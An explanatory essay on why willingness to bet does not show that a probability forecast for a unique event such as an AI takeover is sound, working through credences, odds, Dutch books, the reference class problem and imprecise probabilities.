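# Why willingness to bet does not validate forecasts of unrepeatable events

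## The challenge to bet, and the three things it might test

A probability forecast is a number for how likely an event is. Weather services publish such forecasts every day. Some people also make them for events that have never happened and could hardly happen twice, such as an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world from humans, or the arrival by some year of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A common reply to a forecast like that is "want to bet?" The reasoning is that anyone can state a number, but a person who stakes money on it at least means it. Some go further and treat the bet, or the price in a betting market, as evidence that the number is good.

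Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 20%, Daniel puts it at 0.1%, and Daniel tells Ruth to put money on it. Real people differ by this much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from the spring of 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who are selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were domain experts worried about AI. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, by 2100. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, so the final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

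AI researchers at large are no closer to agreement. In a 2023 survey, they estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), and ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

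### Credence, odds and settlement

Ruth's 20% is a credence, the degree of confidence a person has in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Odds express a credence as a ratio. If a person's credence in an event is *p*, the odds against it are (1 − *p*) / *p* to 1. Ruth's 0.2 gives 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1 against, and Daniel's 0.001 gives 999 to 1 against. Odds of *a* to 1 against correspond to a credence of 1 / (*a* + 1).

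Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the takeover happens and nothing if it does not. To someone who cares only about average winnings, the ticket is worth $100 times their credence, which is $20 for Ruth and ten cents for Daniel. Each would be equally willing to buy or sell at their own price, and the odds that price implies are their fair odds. If Daniel sells Ruth the ticket at any price in between, both expect to gain. At $5, she expects to gain $15 on average and he expects to gain $4.90.

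Every bet also needs a settlement, in which someone decides whether the event occurred and the loser pays. That takes agreed wording, a date, a judge, and two parties who can still pay and collect. These are all hard to secure for a bet on AI catastrophe. One branch of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for a million years, so a bet on that clause could take a million years to settle. When the economist Bryan Caplan made a small bet on the end of the world, the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* had to cover who would inherit the debt and whether biological humans were still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions, which is to tie the forecast to some objective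 measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans.

With enough settled forecasts, an observer can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A single wet day is compatible with a forecast of 70%, 20% or 99%. The forecasts can concern different kinds of events, so a person can be well calibrated over a mixture of elections, mergers and football matches, each of which happens only once. But that mixture cannot yet include a settled forecast of an AI takeover. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same reason for doubting expert surveys about the related case of artificial general intelligence, AI that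 matches humans across the board, because the experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting this particular event.

No event repeats exactly, so "unrepeatable" is a matter of degree. Coin tosses are alike in every way that matters, and tomorrow's weather resembles that of thousands of recorded days. The United States has held some sixty presidential elections, but under conditions that have changed a great deal. An AI takeover has no precedent, yet people still estimate its chance from the frequency of some outcome in a set of past cases, called a reference class. In the 2023 project, the sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. Both classes contain real cases, but they lead to very different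 estimates.

### The case for betting

Near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls betting the usual touchstone of whether someone firmly believes what he asserts or has merely talked himself into it. Someone will often speak as though he could not be wrong, Kant observes, and then "a bet disconcerts him". He may be willing to bet one ducat but not ten, because only at ten does he notice that he may be mistaken. If he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he becomes more diffident still. For Kant, then, the size of the stake someone will accept measures how far his belief goes.

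Jean-Christophe Merle's *Kant's wager?* (2025) sets out the logic of the passage. A person who firmly believes a claim will bet on it, so refusing shows that he lacks firm belief. Accepting does not prove that he has it, since people may bet for other reasons. Even the inference from refusal assumes that nothing else holds the person back. *Accepting Betting* (2013) describes how its author, who was raised Quaker, used to answer every such challenge with "I don't bet".

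Kant also wrote that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants, if experience could settle the question. Spacecraft have since visited every planet known in his day and found no inhabitants.

The modern slogan comes from *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, a 2012 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution. Shortly before that year's American election, the statistician Nate Silver, whose model strongly favoured Barack Obama, offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, thought this inappropriate. Tabarrok replied that a properly designed bet is the best guarantee of a forecaster's disinterest. The model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama, or a probability of 75% to 80%, and Silver should have been willing to take either side at those odds. Tabarrok suggested that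 the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election.

A stake discourages exaggeration because the forecaster expects to lose money by it. Suppose Ruth believes 5% but says 20% for effect. If she has to stand by her number, Daniel can sell her the $100 ticket for $20. She thinks it is worth $5, so the exaggeration costs her $15. In general, the expected cost is the gap between the stated and the real credence, multiplied by the payout. If Ruth really believes 20%, she expects to lose nothing, which is why Tabarrok holds that willingness to bet "signals honest belief". The expected loss depends on an opponent who picks the side that is worse for her. When a coin picks the side, as in the salary scheme, an inflated number on a fixed-payout ticket helps the forecaster as often as it harms her, so the average loss is zero, though the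 size of the swings still grows with the error.

A bet also makes people state their claims precisely. Harford's invented example of a respectable prophecy, that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, gives no date and does not define a crisis. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek's complaint that many bloggers convey an attitude to a position without making any particular criticism of it. Two people cannot agree on the terms of a bet without making specific claims. Tabarrok expects the threat of a bet to make people more careful before they speak. He says the evidence shows that small bets change what people say, but he cites no study there.

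Tyler Cowen, who writes the same blog, worried that expecting people to bet would tax ideas in general, and suggested that scholars' investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that the norm taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. He added that a portfolio combines many questions. Someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the reward for bearing risk all at once, whereas a personal bet can isolate one claim.

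Caplan has turned the slogan into a practice. He keeps a public list of his wagers and has written a "Bettor's Oath", which commits him, when challenged, to bet on his words, refine them, or take them back. *The Silence of the Bets*, published on Bet On It, defends the practice as a way to separate serious thinkers, who state their views clearly, from frivolous ones, who go silent. He claims little for any single wager. He wrote on Econlib (2017) that someone who offers 1,000 to 1 and loses may only have been foolish to offer such odds. He compares betting to tennis, where one match is weak evidence of who is the better player and a ranking is strong evidence.

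In 2020 Caplan reported on Econlib that he had won 21 bets and lost none. If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of such a run would have been about one in two million. When the record was 20 wins, a fellow Econlib blogger called it extraordinary but said he would have expected about 16, since he would have taken most of Caplan's positions himself. If each bet had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of winning all 20 would be a little over 1%. That is still impressive, though far more likely than the one in a million for coin tosses, and part of the skill lay in finding opponents willing to take the worse side. A reader of the 2017 post pointed out that wins are the wrong thing to count. If Ruth is right that each event in some class has a 20% chance, and she pays $5 for tickets that return $100 if the event happens, she will lose about four bets in five and still make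 a lot of money.

### Sincere, coherent, sound

When Daniel tells Ruth to bet, he might be testing whether her stated credence is sincere, coherent or sound. It is sincere if she really holds it, coherent if it fits her other credences under the laws of probability, and sound if the evidence supports it. He might doubt that it is sound even if he accepts that it is sincere and coherent.

A forecast can be sincere, coherent or sound without being all three. An estate agent who privately thinks a house has a 15% chance of selling before Easter, but tells the owners 60% to keep their business, is insincere. A friend who gives 60% to a sale before Easter and 50% to a sale by the end of the year is incoherent, because every sale before Easter is also a sale by the end of the year. A neighbour gives 90% to a sale before Easter because the house is number 8 and he thinks eights are lucky. He is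 sincere, and will buy or sell for $90 a ticket that pays $100 if the house sells by then. He is also coherent, since he gives 10% to no sale before Easter and only 40% to a sale before Easter above the asking price. But his 90% is unsound, because it rests on the house number and ignores that the house has damp, has been on the market for fourteen months, and is in a street where similar houses took two years to sell. If the house does sell before Easter, he will collect on his ticket, but the house number will have had nothing to do with the sale.

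Critics of AI forecasts most often allege the estate agent's fault. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, Prediction Market Prof (2026) dismissed such statements from industry insiders as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk without concern for whether it is true, and guessed that the companies wanted an excuse to cut spending on data centres. This argument relies on motive and offers no direct evidence of what the speakers believe.

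Conduct can be evidence that people believe their forecasts, and some of it involves a far greater sacrifice than a wager. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Hubinger's statement followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up research for AI safety right after receiving a Fields Medal, partly out of fear that AI could kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers admits that he long avoided the subject because he would feel obliged to act if he arrived at a high number. He asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he believed in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

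Coherence is easier to check, since it needs only the person's other numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a worked example with two participants who look ahead to the answer to some yes-or-no question, to which each gives a 20% chance of "yes". The worried participant, now at 25% for catastrophe, would drop to 6.2% on a "yes" and rise to 29.7% on a "no". The sceptic, now at 1%, would rise to 3.37% on a "yes" and fall to 0.41% on a "no". Probability theory requires today's credence to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by the chance of each answer:

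- worried: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%
- sceptical: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

Both pass, and they remain 25 times apart.

Soundness is the hardest to establish. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Harford quotes, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Agreement between forecasters does not show that a forecast is sound either. When researchers put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. Models that learned from much the same text may well repeat the same guess. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, urges policymakers to consider both how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong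 the evidence is that it will not. A single probability leaves this out, since one analyst may offer 9 to 1 against after weighing a mass of evidence on both sides, and another may offer the same odds with almost no evidence.

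## What a single-case probability can be right or wrong about

Whether or not AI systems take control of the world by the end of 2100, the outcome would settle a bet between Ruth and Daniel, but it would not show that 20% or 0.1% had been the correct probability. To judge such a number, it helps to know what it measures, and philosophers disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts their answers under three concepts: a physical feature of the world, a person's degree of confidence, and the support that evidence gives to a claim. A single-case probability, which is the probability of one particular event rather than of a recurring kind of event, can be wrong in a different way under each concept.

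### Frequencies and propensities

The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as a frequency within what he called a *Kollektiv*, an endless series of observations such as throws of a die. The share of each result must approach a fixed limit as the series grows, and must approach the same limit in any sub-series that a gambler could pick out by looking only at earlier results. The alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1 fails the second condition, because a gambler who bets on 1 after every 0 never loses. The probability of a six is the limiting share of sixes within one Kollektiv, and von Mises recognised no other kind of probability.

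In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises declined to give a probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth, because Napoleon's existence is an isolated fact that does not belong to a series of uniform observations. An AI takeover by 2100 is isolated in the same way, so on this account giving it any probability is a mistake, whether 20% or 0.1%. Von Mises did not mind people using "probable" loosely in conversation, just as they use "energy" in ways that physics does not cover. But even for ordinary risks, he held that a healthy man of 40 has a probability of dying within the year only as a member of a large group of such men.

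Karl Popper wanted probabilities for single events, partly because quantum mechanics seemed to need them. In the 1950s he proposed that a probability is a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a given result. He imagined a long run of throws with a loaded die that lands six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is 1/4, yet the chance of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely 1/6. Popper explained that the chance depends on the die and how it is thrown, not on the neighbouring throws.

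On this account, Ruth's number could be false. If the world as it stands has a 3% tendency to end up under AI control by 2100, then 20% and 0.1% are both wrong, whatever evidence the two of them had. This tendency is hard to measure because we can't rerun the century and count the outcomes, as we can with throws of a die. It is also unclear which conditions make up the set-up. They might include the leading laboratories, their governments, and every engineer who will work on the problem in 2060. Popper later took the set-up to be the whole physical situation at the time, which never recurs. If the laws of nature fix the future completely, the tendency is already 0 or 1, and every number in between is false.

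### Belief and evidence

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which they would exchange a bet on it, so Ruth's 20% is a fact only about Ruth. It can be mistaken only if it clashes with her other credences, in which case someone could sell her a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can meet this standard while being 99.9% sure that a particular sentence rules the universe. Such a theory lacks "an analogue of truth" for credences, some way for them to be right or wrong about the world.

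Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who had worked out a similar theory in 1926, went on to ask what makes a degree of belief reasonable, and he judged it by the habit that produces it. Suppose a man concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees that it is yellow. His best degree of belief about any one yellow toadstool is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this test, Ruth's 20% is mistaken if her method, applied to many questions, gives 20% to things that happen 2% of the time. But it is hard to say what her method is. She might be extrapolating from the fate of less intelligent species, trusting the experts who worry most, or judging how new technologies turn out. All three descriptions could fit the same reasoning, and the three habits could differ greatly in accuracy.

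John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), took probability to be a logical relation in which evidence partly implies a claim, as premises can fully imply a conclusion. On this view, a probability is mistaken if it differs from the degree to which the evidence supports the claim, even if everyone accepts that number. Ramsey objected that he could not perceive any such relations and that other people disagreed about them. Timothy Williamson has since defended evidential probability without claiming that it is a matter of logic. He points out that we can sensibly ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence while knowing that everybody is irrationally certain of it. But he resists demands for an operational definition, so his account explains what would make a forecast unsound without supplying a way to calculate the sound one.

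David Lewis connected credence to physical chance in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle. If a person knows that the chance of an event is *x*, and has no information that bypasses the chance, such as a newspaper from 2101, their credence should be *x*. In symbols:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

Here C is the person's credence, ch is the chance, and E is any other evidence that does not reveal the outcome. A person who does not know the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Suppose Ruth gives equal weight to two scenarios. In one, AI is easy to control and the chance of a takeover is 1%. In the other, it is hard to control and the chance is 39%. Her credence should be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 39% = 20%. She is right to hold this credence even though she is certain that the chance is not 20%. If she has made a mistake, it is in the two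 scenarios or the equal weights, and the Principal Principle does not help her choose either.

### The reference class problem

Ruth and Daniel can both read history correctly, apply the same rule, and still get different probabilities, solely because they chose to count different past events. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, if something has happened on all *N* occasions so far, the probability that it will happen on the next is (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). Suppose the thing is a new technology arriving without taking over the world. If Daniel counts a thousand past inventions, the chance that the next one will take over the world is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If Ruth counts only the farming, industrial and electrical revolutions, because she thinks AI belongs with changes of that size, the chance is 1/5, or 20%.

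The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing in the event shows which class is correct. Von Mises accepted that the same fact can be an element of different Kollektivs and have a different probability in each, because he thought none of those values belonged to the event alone. But anyone who has to act on a single number has to choose a class. Insurers narrow theirs by age and type of car. Each refinement leaves fewer cases to count, and the class that matches a particular driver in every respect contains only that driver.

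Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that this problem, usually blamed on frequentism, troubles the other accounts as well. A propensity theorist has to say which features of the set-up count. Laplace's classical account, which shares probability equally among the possible outcomes, depends on how someone divides them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's sides are shorter than six inches is a half if every side length is equally likely, a quarter if every face area is, and an eighth if every volume is. Believers in logical probability have to choose a language in which to describe the evidence, and Ramsey has to choose how to describe the habit.

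Hájek allowed that some versions escape. De Finetti's does because it requires only coherence. Hájek called these "no-theory" theories, since they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or decisions. He proposed treating all probability as conditional, the probability of one thing given another, so that there is no longer a question about the true probability of a takeover given nothing in particular. Ruth still has to decide what to condition on before she can act, and Hájek conceded that this part of the problem remains.

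### The dispute over AI estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) apply the problem to government policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss human extinction from AI, for which loss of control over AI is one of the main uncertainties. They see three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

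Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases cannot support an estimate of the probability of AI extinction because none is similar enough. They grant that similarity is a matter of degree. Car accidents are a fairly easy case, where changing the data set might move an estimate by 20%. Geopolitical events are harder. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had left, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder still. They argue that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

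A good enough theory can substitute for past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and politics.

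Even a long record with a clear trend may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a neat statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. He advises against taking the figure seriously, because the data span three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

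That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a good record on other questions does not validate it, partly because scores barely change when a forecaster overestimates very small risks. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal discusses, supports their description. When researchers asked college graduates for a percentage, the median answer for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. They later showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. These were members of the public, and practised forecasters may be steadier. But people whose answers depend that heavily on how the question is asked can hardly be reporting a settled credence.

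Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should not base policy on the estimates. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, is legitimate only if it gives them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and a number that its author cannot explain is not such a reason. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

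Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends single-event probabilities against the broader charge that they are meaningless. If an expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", listeners will want to know how unlikely, since the same words could describe a landing on Pluto or a voyage to the Andromeda galaxy. The expert can answer with a percentage. Some object that a percentage claims knowledge the expert lacks. Alexander replies that it only describes the balance between outcomes. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin suspected of bias in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two results a stranger has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". Listeners can ask separately how much evidence the number is based on.

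Alexander also says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it 50%, but this goes too far. In the stranger's case the labels are arbitrary, so the two sides are symmetrical, whereas "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" are different kinds of outcome. A person who divided the future into four equally obscure possibilities would give destruction 25%, much as with the cubes. Alexander does not rely on the 50%, since he thinks people know a good deal, including that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But people are often tempted to turn ignorance into a probability. In an example titotal invented, a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes wants to avoid overconfidence, so he gives 5% to a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

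Alexander's best evidence is the forecasting team Samotsvety. If it gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, he argues, 17% has properties that 38% lacks. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Anyone who refuses to call this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Samotsvety's record describes its forecasts as a whole. It supports the 17% as long as impeachment resembles the other events the team has forecast, and an AI takeover resembles them much less. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more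 lightly held" than those about impeachment or Mars, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

A forecast should change as evidence arrives, which is one defence of the estimates against Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a repeat of the same tournament might produce different figures. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera still ran a piece whose headline ruled out an invasion. The rise was informative because everyone could see the troops and because the question was settled within weeks. From a rise in a takeover estimate, a government could still learn that informed people had become more worried, but not whether their initial estimate was sensible.

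A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small either, and the essay's statement that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk looks like a forecast without a number. The reader agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, and asked why they should not also be worth having if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they write that the burden of proof is asymmetric because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That is a reasonable principle about coercion, but it does not support Daniel's 0.1%. The principle also assumes that only the state imposes anything on people, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone else to it without their consent.

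### Ranges instead of single numbers

Perhaps Ruth should not have a single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) sets out the case for this view before arguing against it. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, a person should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next. But suppose a stranger in the street pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact level of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste seems unwarranted, and a faster computer would not help. Keynes thought the same of the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". Many philosophers conclude that the proper response to such evidence is an imprecise credence, a range such as 10% to 80%.

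Suppose Ruth says only that her credence in a takeover lies between 5% and 40%. In Elga's argument, with the sums adapted to her case, she cares only about money, can collect any winnings whether or not the takeover happens, and knows that she will receive two offers in quick succession, with no new evidence in between.

- Bet A: she loses $75 if there is a takeover and wins $25 if there is not.
- Bet B: she wins $80 if there is a takeover and loses $20 if there is not.

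Taking both bets earns Ruth $5 for certain, so refusing both would be foolish. Anyone with a precise credence would take at least one, because Bet A is attractive below 25% and Bet B above 20%. Ruth's range runs from below 20% to above 25%. If a range leaves her free to take or refuse any bet that looks good at one end and bad at the other, she may refuse A, then refuse B, and miss out on the $5.

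A stricter rule could tell her to bet as if her credence were the midpoint, 22.5%. She would then value a $100 ticket on a takeover at exactly $22.50, but evidence too vague for an exact credence is also too vague for an exact price. Elga also considers the possibility that refusing Bet A narrows her range to between 25% and 40%, so that she accepts B. But that would mean she changed her mind about AI because she refused a bet, with no new evidence. He concludes that a perfectly rational person always has sharp credences.

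Defenders of ranges found a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed, as he concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Under this rule, Ruth picks the option whose worst expected result, over her whole range, is best. When she is offered only one of the bets, its worst expected result is −$15, so she declines. When she is offered both, she reasons ahead. If she takes A, she will want B too, since adding B raises her worst expected result from −$15 to a certain $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end with nothing. So she takes both. Elga notes a drawback, which is that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

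The rescue depends on Ruth predicting at the first bet what she will do at the second. Anna Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that such predictions are unreliable because a person with imprecise credences will bet unstably. She thinks there may still be an answer, though one that "does not come cheap". Others, including Bradley and Steele (2014) in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, maintain that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

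Even if Elga were entirely right, it would not help Ruth much. He says his conclusion does not require everyone with the same evidence to have the same credence. Credences of 8% and 30% may be equally rational, provided that each person is exact. Ruth does badly on the two bets because she has no definite number, and Daniel's number would fix that as well as any other.

### "Sound" without a frequency

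For an event with no frequency, whether a credence is sound seems to depend on whether the evidence supports it, as Keynes and Williamson held. There is no frequency for it to match, and it need not match the physical chance, since Ruth was right to hold 20% when she knew that the chance was either 1% or 39%. Nobody can calculate how strongly the evidence supports a credence about a takeover, but people can find faults in the reasoning behind a number without waiting for the outcome.

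Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances, which titotal retells, had such a fault. On the eve of the first debate, Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages, given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied to get about 1.6%. He probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when surviving the early ones is evidence that a candidate will survive the rest. Silver later acknowledged that the reasoning was wrong. A critic could have made this objection before anyone had voted, and it would have been just as good if Trump had lost. Estimates of the chance of AI takeover often multiply the chances that someone builds powerful AI, that its goals are harmful, and that attempts to control it fail. They are open to the same criticism if the later figures ignore what the earlier steps would reveal.

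Faults like this rule out some numbers, but several may remain. Ruth's 20% is defensible if her reasons bear on whether AI could take over, if she has taken account of the long record of harmless inventions that Daniel relies on, and if she would have given a different number had the evidence been different. Daniel's 0.1% has to meet the same conditions, which for him include explaining why AI belongs with a thousand ordinary inventions. If both numbers meet them, the evidence is too weak to decide between the two.

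## What accepting a bet reveals about belief

When Daniel tells Ruth to bet, he assumes that the price she will pay shows what she believes. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently built their theories of probability on that assumption in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti wrote that the probability a person gives to an event "is revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet" (quoted in Jean Baccelli, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, 2019). In de Finetti's procedure, the person names a price for a ticket and an opponent then chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, so naming a false price is costly.

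Ramsey considered betting a basically sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. He therefore wanted to measure how much a person values things before measuring what they believe. He started with an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. If they do not mind which result wins them the better of two prizes, they must give each result a credence of one half. Ramsey could then use that event to build a scale of value. If someone is indifferent between a prize and an even chance of a better or a worse one, that prize lies halfway between the other two. Suppose a weekend in Paris is worth 100 on Ruth's scale, a good dinner 20 and staying at home 0. If she is indifferent between the dinner and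 a ticket that sends her to Paris if a takeover happens and otherwise leaves her at home, her credence in a takeover is 20%.

### What a Dutch book rules out

Ramsey and de Finetti both saw that a person whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose Ruth prices three tickets, each of which pays $100 if an AI takeover happens in a given period. She values the ticket for the period up to 2050 at $12, the ticket for 2051 to 2100 at $13, and the ticket for the whole period up to 2100 at $20. An opponent with no opinion about AI can sell her the first two tickets for $25 and buy the third from her for $20. If a takeover happens by 2100, she collects $100 on one of her tickets and owes $100 on the one she sold. If none happens, no ticket pays, so she loses $5 either way.

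Ruth could avoid the loss by refusing to trade, but her prices would still be inconsistent. Together, the two tickets she bought pay what the third one pays, yet she values that payoff at $25 as two tickets and $20 as one. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how someone describes the options.

Ruth can repair her prices by lowering the separate tickets to $9 and $11. Daniel, who gives a takeover a 0.1% chance, might price the same three tickets at four cents, six cents and ten cents. Nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them. By each person's own credences, the average gain on any ticket bought or sold at their fair price is zero, so the average gain on any bundle of such tickets is also zero. A bundle that lost money in every case would have a negative average, so no such bundle exists.

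A middleman could still make a guaranteed profit of $19.90 by buying a ticket from Daniel for ten cents and selling it to Ruth for $20. His profit comes from their disagreement, and it would be the same whichever of them had the better evidence.

The economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler use a similar idea to ask when a trade makes both sides better off. If two people trade only because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be wrong. They propose that a trade should count as an improvement only if both parties could share some belief under which each would still want it. Fire insurance meets this condition because a household and an insurer can agree about the risk of fire and still both gain, since the household is much less able to bear the loss. If Ruth and Daniel care only about average winnings, her purchase of a ticket at $5 does not meet it, because any shared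 credence above 5% makes the trade a bad one for Daniel and any below 5% makes it a bad one for Ruth.

This would not have troubled de Finetti, who, as the philosopher Joseph Berkovitz explains, rejected the idea that people's probabilities are guesses about objective ones. But anyone deciding whether to believe Ruth or Daniel needs more than the Dutch book argument.

### One set of choices, two sets of credences

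In 1990 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an example in which a bettor's price does not show what her credence is. So Ruth's price may not even show Daniel what her credence is, let alone that it is sound.

Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a woman is offered three tickets, one for each rate, each paying $1 if its rate occurs. If she is indifferent between the tickets, and a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must give each rate a credence of 1/3.

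An observer who thinks in yen can describe the same choices differently. The woman could change a dollar immediately at whichever rate held, so she is indifferent between 100 yen if the rate is 100, 125 yen if it is 125, and 150 yen if it is 150. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, she must think the first rate the most likely, since she accepts the smallest prize there. Her credences must then be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, or about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27.

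Both descriptions predict every choice she will make between tickets in either currency. They cannot both be right about what she values, because a dollar and a yen cannot both keep their value while the exchange rate between them changes. But her choices do not show which currency keeps its value, if either does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, later examined what the currency of payment implies for the ranking of decisions in general.

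The example relies on state-dependent utility, where the same sum of money can be worth more or less to a person depending on which event occurs. Someone who maximises expected utility evaluates each option by multiplying their credence in each possible state of the world by the value of what they would receive in it, then adding up the products. Their choices depend only on those products. An observer can therefore replace the credence *p* in a state with any other positive number *q*, provided that the new credences still add up to 1, and multiply the value of money in that state by *p*/*q* without changing any of the products or choices.

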